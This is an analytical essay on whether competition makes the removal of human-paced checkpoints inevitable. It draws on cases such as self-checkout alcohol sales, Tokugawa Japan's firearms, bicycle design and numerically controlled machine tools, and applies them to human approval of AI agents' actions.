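# Is the removal of human-paced checkpoints inevitable? Historical cases and what they imply for AI

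## What a human-paced checkpoint is and what "inevitable" could mean

Many automated processes stop at some point and wait for a person. A supermarket self-checkout does this when a customer tries to buy alcohol. The Los Angeles Times, in *California bill banning alcohol sales at self-checkout stands advances* (2011), described two shoppers who scanned wine at a store near the University of Southern California. The machine froze until a clerk came over to confirm that the buyer was at least 21.

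A stop like this is a human-paced checkpoint, a point where a process cannot continue until a person has had time to understand and decide. Laboratories, cockpits, polling stations, stock exchanges and missile forces have, or once had, such checkpoints. So does software development, where AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands) often pause for a person's approval. Checkpoints take time, and somebody usually benefits when one is removed. The faster the rest of the process runs, the more the wait stands out. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent does a programmer's work quickly, reading and checking may take up a growing share of the total effort, even if a review takes no longer than before.

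Some people think competition removes such checkpoints regardless of what anyone wants, because a firm or state that waits loses to one that doesn't. Others think people choose which checkpoints to remove and could choose differently.

### Waiting is different from reading

A human-paced checkpoint gives a person time, but whether they can use it depends on what they have to look at. Material is human-legible if a person can read and check it without trusting the machine that produced it. A process is often both human-paced and human-legible, but it can be either without the other.

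Age checks show how a step can still wait for a person after that person can no longer inspect the evidence directly. Under the licensing rules for England and Wales, proof of age must include a physical security feature such as a hologram or an ultraviolet mark. Bar staff can tilt a card and see the hologram for themselves. In June 2026, the Home Office laid regulations that would let customers use a registered digital service instead, according to *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026), a UK government blog post. In August the order still needed Parliament's approval, according to a follow-up post, *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026). ACS's *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol* gives shopkeepers one example of how this could work, in which the customer holds up a phone and a member of staff verifies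 it with a second phone or tablet. The sale still waits for the staff member, who now relies on one device's check of another. This may well be worthwhile, since a forged card can fool a tired bartender, but asking only whether a human is still involved would miss that staff can no longer check the proof for themselves.

AI agents present the opposite problem, because their text is readable but arrives too fast. An agent produces a running record of its plans, reasoning and tool use, much of it in ordinary language. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users face more of this material than they can meaningfully review in the time they have, and that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable. Even a patient reader can miss errors in such a record. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*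 (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants missed small but impactful errors when they checked an agent's work through a wordy step-by-step display. Legibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a record can be so long that a person can understand each line without being able to check the whole.

The timing of a checkpoint also matters. Reichel and colleagues argue that a developer needs enough information to understand a decision and an opportunity to influence it. Their example is an agent that picks a major software component to build on, then writes further code and tests on top of it. A developer who reviews the work afterwards may understand the choice but still need to redo much of the work to reverse it. Stopping the agent earlier avoids that rework, but the stop may come before anyone knows enough to decide. Reichel and colleagues therefore distinguish speed,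 the amount of output per unit of time, from pace, the way that speed is spread over time. A process can be fast on average and still stop at the few points where stopping helps. Their paper is a research proposal based on a review of 20 sources, and it has no measurements yet of how much such stops help.

### Invention, use and the human check

Arguments about inevitability tend to treat three questions as one: whether someone will invent a technology, whether people will use it, and whether its use will include a human check. Answering one often does little to answer the others.

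Self-checkout shows how far apart they can be. California's supermarkets were already using the machines by 2011, when the California Legislature (2011) considered a bill against selling alcohol through them, on the grounds that such sales made it easier for minors to buy, let drunk customers buy more, and helped thieves. The bill became law. Some stores already had a checkpoint on their machines, but Beverage Law's *California Grocers Association v. ABC, Part 1* (2013) reports that a state appeals court ruled in September 2013 that this was not enough. The ban applied even where the till locked until a clerk had checked the buyer's identity face to face and released the sale with an employee code. Elsewhere in the country, according to Alcohol Justice, a group that campaigns against alcohol sales at self-checkouts, a customer can complete the purchase by scanning the bar code on an identity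 card.

The same widely used invention therefore has three different arrangements for the human check: a cashier for the whole sale, a clerk who releases a lock, and a scanner with no clerk. Nobody could have predicted from the machine alone which arrangement a given state would end up with.

The example also gives the other side some support. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California grocers push to allow alcohol sales at self-checkout* reports that California is the only state that bans self-checkout sales of every type of alcohol, and that the state's grocers want the ban lifted. The Los Angeles Times noted that the grocery clerks' union had pushed for the bill. A believer in competitive pressure would say that the checkpoint survives in one state, despite constant efforts to remove it, because the people whose jobs depend on it had enough votes.

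In debates about AI, people often use evidence that a technology can't be uninvented to argue that its use can't be controlled. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA: "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Dally's reason was that AI algorithms are widely published, which is a good reason to think that nobody can uninvent them. The study also describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal applied the same sense of inevitability to argue that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible, which is a claim about use. The publication of algorithms is weaker evidence for that claim, and it is no evidence on whether a bank that uses AI must have a person review refused loans.

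The three questions are not fully independent, though. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's main selling point is its ability to work alone, so oversight can take away part of what the buyer paid for. When a technology is valuable because it works without a person, widespread use creates pressure to weaken or remove the human check.

### Three strengths of the claim

Even when the question is about one particular checkpoint, calling its removal "inevitable" can mean three things. It can mean that the checkpoint will be removed whatever anyone does. It can mean that the checkpoint will be removed unless competing firms or states agree to keep it or some authority makes them all keep it. Or it can mean only that removal is likely.

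*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws a similar distinction between "strong" and "weak" camps in predictions about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. The strong camp includes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that technology was bound to transform humanity beyond recognition, whatever the technical route. The weak camp includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who predicted a similar outcome if current trends continue and if machines far more intelligent than people are feasible. The paper has no separate label for the claim about rivals, although Vinge added competition to his argument in 1993, saying that people would stop at nothing to be first. That claim deserves its own label because it is the only one of the three that specifies what could prevent the outcome.

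Different evidence bears on each claim. The "whatever anyone does" claim is false if there is one solid case of people keeping or restoring a checkpoint that somebody had the means and motive to remove. Eisikovits offers something close in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* American school districts that had tolerated phones in class began to ban them as evidence mounted that phones were harming teenagers' mental health, and Eisikovits concludes that "what seemed fixed turned out to be alterable." That seems right for phones in schools, but school districts hardly compete with each other over phones, so the example is weak evidence about markets or armies.

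A defender of the strongest claim can also reply "not yet", so nothing could count against the prediction unless it has a date. The historian Henry Adams did give a date for his prediction, according to Fisher and Severini. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The claim that checkpoints disappear unless rivals coordinate is harder to refute. California's ban is not a counterexample, because the law bound every shop in the state at once, which is a form of coordination. A counterexample would be a checkpoint that lasts among real competitors with no law, treaty or industry rule requiring it, for instance because customers prefer the firms that keep it. Monopolies provide another test, because if one with no rival in sight drops a checkpoint to save money, competition cannot have been the cause.

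A single case is weak evidence for or against the claim that removal is likely. Testing that claim requires knowing what share of the checkpoints that somebody stood to gain from removing were still there twenty years later. We can't estimate that share from a handful of well-known cases, which are well known partly because they were unusual. Historical cases are much better for testing the two stronger claims.

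Believing that something is inevitable can help to bring it about, which complicates all three. Fisher and Severini argue that the expectation of transformative AI itself creates pressure to get there first. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay in the magazine Technology and Society, gives a historical parallel. In a letter of August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that bombs of a new type were possible and drew attention to German activity. The letter helped to start the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany, it turned out, never mounted a sustained programme. A race can therefore look like proof that competition leaves no choice, even when one side is not really competing.

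### Determinism and social construction

Technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows a largely fixed course and society adapts to it, underlies the competition view. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts that go by this name in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Smith and Marx. This summary follows a review of the book by Martin, of the University of Wollongong. On the normative account, standards such as efficiency and productivity have become detached from political and ethical values, so an organisation drops a slow step without asking what it was for. On the nomological account, technology determines social practice with the necessity of a law of nature, so a given machine leads to a particular kind of society. The usual example is the economist Robert Heilbroner's essay "Do machines make history?" On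 the unintended-consequences account, people cannot foresee what their technologies will do, so they end up with outcomes they never chose.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account is both technological and deterministic. If efficiency wins because managers value it, the cause is their values, which could change. If a technology's effects surprise everyone, that doesn't make those effects necessary. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the same collection on the blog The Frailest Thing, Bimber also thought the nomological account implausible as a theory of history and wanted the word "determinism" dropped from the debate. Martin remarks that it is hard to find a historian of technology who holds the view.

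This matters for checkpoints because "it will go whatever anyone does" is a nomological claim, while most of the reasons people give for it are normative: the step is slow, it is expensive, and nobody will put up with it. These reasons reflect what people currently value. They may be accurate, and the values may be very hard to change, but that is a different kind of obstacle from a law of history. Arguments from military and economic competition are harder to classify, because competition lets rivals punish anyone whose values differ.

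The opposing tradition is the social construction of technology, whose best-known statement is by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. It holds that the groups with a stake in a technology settle its form, which could have been different. Its supporters collect cases in which a society had a technology available but did something else. One chapter of the 1994 collection finds that social barriers kept block printing, horse harnessing and wheeled transport out of the mainstream in Islamic countries. Most historians of technology lean this way, but public talk about AI mostly does not. The Technology and Society essay complains that senators and computer scientists alike describe AI as a force that acts on people from outside, which leaves people to put up guardrails. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) goes further. It argues that essays by the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI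 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, present the decisions of particular firms and investors as the direction in which history was already going. That may be so, but the belief that history was going that way could still be true even if it suits the people who spread it.

Determinists and constructivists may disagree partly because they look at technological change on different scales. The historian Thomas Misa observed that determinism is hard to sustain once one looks at the details, while large trends disappear from view at close range. Because case studies are detailed, they will tend to turn up committees, lawsuits and accidents, and so to favor the constructivist view, unless they also follow events long enough to show whether any of those details changed the outcome.

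### What the cases have to show

This report tests the two views against eight cases: recombinant DNA research, airline cockpits, voting, stock markets and bank transfers, nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, human review of automated government and credit decisions, approval of AI coding agents' actions, and AI reasoning that people can read.

The historical cases cover three outcomes in which people resisted speed to some degree. Sometimes they delayed a technology's arrival. Sometimes they redirected a technology, so that it went ahead in a different form with the human check in a different place. Sometimes they kept a human step even though a faster method was available. The set also needs cases in which checkpoints were removed, because from the survivors alone we could learn only that survival is possible, not what the lost checkpoints lacked.

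Five facts about each case make it possible to compare them:

- **What the checkpoint was.** This includes who had to decide, and whether that person could read what was in front of them.
- **What it cost.** If a checkpoint costs almost nothing, its survival is weak evidence against competitive pressure.
- **Who gained from removing it.** The people who pay for a delay are often different from the people it protects.
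- **What decided its fate.** A law that binds everyone fits the claim about rivals. A firm that holds out alone does not.
- **What happened afterwards.** A pause that ends after two years may have been a slow removal all along, and a checkpoint that people removed may come back after an accident.

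## The argument that competition removes slow checkpoints

The argument from competition is that companies or armies that don't wait for a slow checkpoint sell more or win more battles than rivals that do, and eventually hold most of the market or territory. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone wanting the checkpoint gone, or on how good the reasons for waiting are.

People often combine the argument about competition with an older claim that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order. The two rest on different evidence, and only the argument about competition directly addresses the disadvantage of waiting for a person.

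### The order of invention

Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that the steam mill follows the hand mill because technology develops in a fixed order. A society can't reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors who work independently often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology also rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he guessed that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

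Heilbroner also explained why technologies should appear in a certain order. A society can build a technology only if it knows how and its industries can make it. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful engine needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton later struggled to fit a piston to one. Heilbroner thought this made a rough order plausible enough to investigate, though he didn't regard it as proof.

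Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply much the same reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. The essay, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". They argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and their evidence includes inventions that different people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's designs for a telephone reached the patent office on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also compare whole civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed apart from his for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

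Simultaneous invention is good evidence about how inventions arise. If Bell had never filed, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time. It is weaker evidence that problems have a single solution. A footnote in Heilbroner's essay quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner cited these clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they also mean that people had several methods to choose from. We also can't tell from two telephone designs turning up on one day whether callers would have to wait for an operator.

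Heilbroner argued that a given technology needs a particular kind of workforce and supervision. He expected supervision to grow, because intricate production processes need more elaborate internal controls. On that reasoning, advanced machinery could create checkpoints as well as remove them. He also argued that engineers design machines around the education and wages of the available workers, so a machine partly reflects the society that built it. He called his position "soft determinism," a phrase he borrowed from William James.

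Heilbroner ends with an even milder claim, that determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which markets had released technical change while the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He thought it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology. This conclusion is closer to the conditional claim that checkpoints disappear unless some authority makes everyone keep them, even though the essay is the usual example of nomological determinism.

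### Momentum and selection

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied large systems such as electricity networks, argued that they become harder to control over time. While a system is young, the groups around it can still shape it. Later, companies have invested money in equipment, engineers have built careers on the system, and other industries have come to rely on it. Hughes called the result momentum, meaning that the system now shapes its surroundings more than they shape it. People can still redirect it, but doing so is much harder.

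Momentum can keep a system slow as well as fast. The staff, training and equipment that a system builds up around a checkpoint help keep it in place, while a system that grew up without one is hard to slow down later. Hughes's idea therefore suggests that early decisions about checkpoints matter a lot, but it doesn't predict what those decisions will be.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation for the direction of technological change, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves around a technology in many ways, but military and economic competition rewards some of those ways and punishes others, which pushes societies onto similar paths. The theory attributes this pressure to rivals rather than to the technology itself, so it can withstand most of the historians' objections to determinism. It is also compatible with those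 historians' views, because Dafoe treated it as one case of a broader theory of selection that also covers constructivist accounts.

Like Misa, Dafoe thought that determinism holds better at large scales. Competition is a plausible reason. One firm can keep an expensive practice for years if its owners like it, but a whole industry is less likely to keep it for a century. A single checkpoint, such as a clerk who unlocks a till, is a very small social arrangement. If Dafoe is right, we should therefore be more confident that people will take part in a shrinking share of decisions than that any particular checkpoint will disappear.

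In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict a large-scale loss of human influence without any machine seizing power. People lose influence because AI systems become more competitive than they are at work, at making decisions and eventually at most of what a society needs doing. They think economies and states have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without human labour, which has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century. Once that dependence ends, economies and states are under much less pressure to look after people.

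They make the argument from competition most plainly when they discuss firms. They argue that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind one that hands over control, and may become uncompetitive. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the human skills for it. If that happened to reviewing, a firm might keep its checkpoint but find after some years that nobody on the staff could use it well, which would make removing it look sensible.

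This argument reasons from incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how much firms gain by dropping oversight. The size of that gain matters a great deal, including for coding agents, where some measurements exist.

### How fast a costly check would disappear

Some simple arithmetic shows why even a modest cost could be fatal. Suppose a market has two kinds of firm, identical except that "keepers" wait for a person and the others don't. In each period the others grow by a factor *g*, and the checkpoint cuts the keepers' growth factor by a fraction *c*, to *g*(1 − *c*). The ratio of keepers to non-keepers then changes by a factor of (1 − *c*) every period. If the two groups start out equal, the ratio after *t* periods is

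(1 − *c*)^*t*

Keepers fall to 1% of the market when this ratio reaches 1/99, which takes ln 99 / −ln(1 − *c*) periods. That is about 21 periods at *c* = 20%, 90 at *c* = 5%, and 457 at *c* = 1%. The common growth factor *g* drops out, so a boom that raises every firm's growth equally doesn't help keepers hold their share.

However, these costs are larger than they look. A firm that grows by 10% a year has a growth factor of 1.10. If a checkpoint cuts that factor by 5%, the firm grows by 4.5% a year, less than half as fast. A 20% cut would make it shrink by 12% a year while its rivals grew. Few single checkpoints can have effects that large, and an approval that adds 5% to the cost of one small task will have a far smaller effect.

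The keepers in this example can also survive with a small share of the market. After 90 years at 4.5% growth, they would be about fifty times their original size, although their rivals would be a hundred times larger than them. A family firm could be content with that. A state whose neighbour had a hundred times its military strength might not last, so the same gap is more dangerous in war than in trade.

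The output lost to a checkpoint can also rise when the checkpoint itself hasn't changed. If a job takes ten hours and its review takes one, dropping the review would let a team do 10% more jobs in the same time. If AI cuts the job to one hour and the review still takes an hour, dropping the review would double the team's output. This seems to me the best reason to think that AI will threaten checkpoints that survived earlier machines. It applies only where the review holds up the work, since a team that can do other jobs while it waits loses much less.

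### Two ways out of the squeeze

The result depends on keepers losing growth that the others don't lose. A rule that imposes the checkpoint on everyone multiplies both growth factors by the same (1 − *c*), so the ratio stays the same whatever *c* is. Every firm may be poorer, but the checkpoint gives none an advantage over the others.

Such a rule works best when customers can't easily go elsewhere. A Californian who wants a bottle of wine tonight won't drive to Nevada to avoid a cashier. Software crosses borders more easily, so a national rule may shift the competition from firms to countries. Countries would then face the same pressure to remove checkpoints, unless they too agreed on a rule.

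Kulveit and colleagues also object that firms can change the rules. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion, and friendlier policy will bring them more profit to spend. If they are right, a law only postpones the problem. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing jobs or influence also organise, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Settling the disagreement requires evidence of how long such rules have lasted when somebody was paying to get rid of them.

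A checkpoint can also prevent at least as much lost growth as it causes. Suppose that keeping one reduces a firm's growth factor by a fraction *c*, while firms without one lose a fraction *L* to mistakes that a person would have caught. The ratio of keepers to non-keepers is then multiplied by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *L*) each period. If *L* is at least as large as *c*, that ratio stays the same or rises, even without a law requiring checkpoints.

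The benefit of keeping a checkpoint may take a long time to become visible. Suppose the checkpoint costs a firm 5% of its value each period, and firms without it lose half their value in an accident every tenth period. After nine periods, the firms that kept the checkpoint are only 63% as large as their rivals, and dropping it looks like the better choice. After the tenth, they are about 20% larger. Firms whose investors gave up in the eighth period would not last long enough to see this.

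The loss also has to fall on the firm that took the risk. If a bank's automated system wrongly refuses loans and only the applicants suffer, *L* is close to zero for the bank, however great the harm. Liability law can shift such losses back to the firm, which gives the firm a reason to keep the checkpoint even if the law doesn't require one.

### Nuclear power, cloning and regulated use

Barnett and colleagues believe that attempts to hold back a very valuable technology only delay it. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. They acknowledge the obvious counterexamples: the United States came close to ending nuclear power, and the world has so far refrained from cloning people.

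They answer that nuclear power had substitutes, since a country without reactors can still burn coal or gas, or build dams. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because those have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Cloning, they argue, would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a serious competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

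I find the essay's answer on nuclear power fairly convincing, but applied to checkpoints it supports the other side. The substitute for a machine that runs without a human check is the same machine with one. If the checked version works about as well for nearly the same price, then by the essay's own reasoning it should be easy to require. The unchecked machine is comparable to nuclear weapons only if the check is expensive. The answer on cloning is another "not yet" without a date, but it does identify what to look for, a quick and overwhelming advantage, and Barnett and colleagues expect AI to provide one.

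They also concede that, although giving up a transformative technology altogether is not possible, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." A human-paced checkpoint looks like this kind of regulation, because people have built the technology and are using it, and a rule determines where it must stop and wait. Read this way, the essay is compatible with keeping nearly every checkpoint anyone has proposed.

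The rest of the essay supports the opposite conclusion. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. One gives workers better tools, such as vacuum cleaners, but still needs a worker in every room. The other uses robots, and a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect the second approach to win in almost every job because it removes the human bottleneck, which a human-paced checkpoint would partly restore.

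How much it puts back depends on what the person has to approve. If somebody must sign off every room, the number of people limits the number of rooms, and the robots are hardly worth buying. If somebody must approve each new cleaning chemical before the robots use it, one decision covers a thousand rooms and adds almost no expense. The concession is therefore valuable for occasional decisions with wide effects, but much less so for frequent ones. Delay also has value even if it is temporary, as even a self-described technodeterminist argues in a reply to the essay, *Water Above the Ocean*. For example, a checkpoint that lasts thirty years can protect someone for all of that time.

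### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867, is often cited as a society that rejected a powerful technology. The story comes mostly from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises Perrin's claim that from 1637 Japan went more than two centuries without using guns and had hardly any left. If true, this would be a striking case of people choosing to give up a military technology. Enomoto suggests that the story appealed to readers in the 1970s who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

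Historians of Japan have rejected the story. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that guns were surprisingly common in villages. For much of the period, people regarded them as farm implements for scaring or killing animals that ate crops. The figures Enomoto collects from Japanese scholarship are also hard to reconcile with a gun-free country. Peasants in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class owned 200.

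So people kept their guns but controlled how they used them. Domains registered peasants' guns, and villages decided who could have them. Enomoto describes a man who asked to go on using his gun the following year. The village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody more trustworthy. That is a human-paced checkpoint in almost the strict sense, and it had little downside because villagers used the guns mainly against wild boar, not human rivals. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Rebellious villagers brought guns to protests and used them for signalling. Lords held back partly because the central government restricted firing on peasants, but largely because they would have lost their legitimacy by doing so.

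The history of guns as weapons tests the argument from competition more directly. *Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) begins with the wars before unification, when regional lords fought each other for survival. Those wars ended slow customs. In the old tales, a warrior recited his lineage before he joined battle and then fought for personal glory. By the late sixteenth century, commanders could execute a man for leaving the ranks to fight a duel. The reasoning appears in a set of maxims from about 1481: the price of one famous sword would buy a hundred spears, and a hundred spearmen could protect an entire flank.

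European-style firearms reached Japan in 1543, so Morillo could check which changes came first. Strong regional governments, larger armies and the shift to infantry were all under way before guns arrived or had spread widely, so guns didn't start these changes. This counts against the idea that technology itself drives history. It fits Dafoe's version much better, because military competition drove the changes and would have favoured massed infantry with or without gunpowder.

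The competition ended when the Tokugawa unified Japan, and in 1640 they closed the country to most outsiders. Morillo writes that the rapid development of weapons virtually came to a halt because the rulers now wanted stability and no rival was forcing them to improve. The flintlock, which replaced the matchlock in European armies, was known in Japan by 1643 but remained a curiosity there. Regional lords still had their own domains and soldiers, but a political settlement kept these potential rivals from competing for about two centuries.

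Japan's break from military competition ended when foreign rivals arrived. In 1853, American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry appeared off the coast and demanded that Japan open its ports. Morillo suggests that the age of warring states in effect resumed in the 1850s after a break of 250 years. The shogunate had to let the domains rearm, and lords from outlying domains helped to bring it down in 1868. Supporters of the competition view can fairly say that Japan had only postponed the contest, and that the delay left it dangerously behind in military strength. But foreign pressure doesn't explain everything. Howell argues that villagers began to see their guns differently in the 1840s, before Perry, because they feared masterless samurai and other armed outsiders.

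Japan replaced its old weapons but still required permission to own weapons. In 1872, with the country newly exposed to foreign military competition, the new government barred civilians from owning military-style firearms without a licence and required owners to register them. The rule did not cover hunting guns. Competition between states had put strong pressure on Japan's army to abandon the matchlock, but it put no comparable pressure on the officials who decided whether a civilian could own a rifle.

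## The argument that people choose which checkpoints go

A firm that drops a checkpoint because its rivals did has still made a decision, and somebody decided what the firms would compete on. Opponents of the competition view accept that costs and rivals matter, but argue that these usually leave several outcomes open and that the people with the most say pick one. Their best evidence is about bicycles and machine tools, so applying it to checkpoints requires further argument.

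### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out a method for explaining why a technology takes the form it does, and applied it to the bicycle. They argue that the usual account, in which the high-wheeled penny-farthing led directly to the modern bicycle, was constructed in hindsight. Around 1880 many designs were serious rivals. Some that now look odd went on sale, while Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain to the rear wheel and looks like an ancestor of today's bicycle, failed commercially.

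The method starts with the "relevant social groups", whose members share an understanding of what the machine is. Penny-farthing riders were mostly young men who rode for sport. Women were not supposed to ride penny-farthings. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. People who hated bicycles also count as a group, since some threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into the wheels.

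The researcher then lists the problems each group had with the machine and the available solutions. A fault is a problem only if it bothers some group, and the solution needn't be technical. For example, women had trouble riding a high-wheel bicycle in a skirt, which could be solved by a different bicycle or by a change in attitudes to women in trousers.

This leads to what Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility: groups can understand the same object so differently that they push its design in different directions. The pedals of a penny-farthing turned the front wheel directly, so at a given pedalling rate the bicycle's speed was proportional to the wheel's radius. Sporting riders therefore wanted bigger wheels, and one model of 1892 had a wheel 56 inches across. Women and older men worried that on such a high bicycle they could be thrown over the handlebars when the wheel hit a stone.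 Designers thinking of these riders made the front wheel smaller and moved the saddle back.

Eventually the argument stops and one design becomes what everybody means by the word, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. They say this took from 1879 to 1898 for the safety bicycle. The original problem doesn't have to be solved, as long as the groups involved regard it as solved. Sometimes people try to persuade others that a problem is solved without solving it. The makers of the Facile bicycle, for example, advertised "almost absolute safety" although engineers knew that its height and forward seat were dangerous.

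Closure can also come when a design turns out to solve a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and passers-by laughed at it. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air-filled tyres beat every other bicycle on the track, and before long no serious racer used anything else.

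Pinch and Bijker reply to the competition view that nothing made a race the natural test of a bicycle, even though riders who kept their old tyres lost races. Speed need not be a bicycle's most important quality, and a track is not much like a road. Customers can also choose how to judge AI agents. An approval step is only a drawback if they compare agents by how many tasks they finish in an hour, but it may increase sales if they compare them by how often they delete the wrong files. Once people have chosen a measure, competition may determine which checkpoints survive. Choosing the measure is harder in war, where no organiser can change the rules.

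### Designs that settle an argument in advance

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that a design can settle a political question without anyone debating it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* retells one of his examples, a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was expensive to buy but picked tomatoes quickly and cheaply, so it suited large farms. About 32,000 jobs in the industry disappeared. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that helped a few private interests. Many people dismissed such critics as opponents of progress.

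The researchers had built a machine that only large farms could afford, which affected who could stay in business, but Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against the farmworkers. Similarly, a programmer who gives an AI agent no way to pause has already decided that nobody will approve its actions, perhaps without noticing that there was a decision to make.

Adding the pause later is usually harder. Winner wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place. This is close to Hughes's idea of momentum.

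Another part of Winner's argument is closer to determinism. He thought some technologies practically require a particular political arrangement. His example was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. If he was right, a technology can sometimes lead people to put its use under human control.

### Who programs the machine tool

The historian David Noble studied a case in which a decision moved from one group of workers to another. Traditionally, a machinist using a machine tool to cut metal into parts read the drawing, planned the cut and watched it happen, ready to slow down or stop if something sounded wrong.

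After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate this work. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* traces the first, record-playback, to General Electric in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The second, numerical control, started from a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer could turn into cutting commands in an office without touching the machine.

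With both methods, a person planned the cut once and the machine repeated it many times, so no machinist had to decide how to make each copy. The methods differed in who planned the cut and whether that person had learned the trade by cutting metal.

The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. Record-playback had no comparable sponsor. The early numerical control machines performed poorly, which Noble blames partly on their developers, who assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't realise how much unwritten knowledge machinists had. The machines were also too expensive for small firms.

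In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that managers' wish for control helped to explain why numerical control won out over record-playback. Record-playback still depended on a skilled machinist, who often belonged to a union and could influence how fast the job ran. Numerical control offered a way to move that knowledge to office staff who answered to management. Noble also rejected the idea that the better technology must have won. He thought industry rarely tests rival machines fairly, so a machine may survive because its backers are powerful.

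The usual reply is that numerical control suited aircraft parts better than recording did. A recording can contain only movements a machinist can make, and some aircraft parts have curved surfaces that require a tool to move in several directions at once. A programmer can calculate such a path and change a dimension without cutting a new part by hand. The Air Force therefore had a good reason to pay for numerical control even if it had no interest in weakening unions.

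That explains the Air Force's choice well, but not why ordinary factories with simpler parts had so little chance to buy record-playback. British experience suggests that public money mattered a great deal. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects in the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. The expected market never appeared, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. British managers presumably wanted control over their workers too, so the desire for control alone was not enough to create a market. That desire may have had more influence on how factories used the machines once they had them.

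Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology. One dispute about it appeared in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought Noble overstated how far automation takes skill away from workers. B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that small workshops didn't fit Noble's account. In these shops an experienced machinist usually planned the cut and ran the machine, whereas aerospace companies had separated the two jobs.

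Kuttner also claimed that small workshops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. Fallows replied with a 1983 industry survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of them. Kuttner's workshops were therefore probably less typical than he thought, but they still count against the idea that numerical control itself forced firms to take programming away from machinists.

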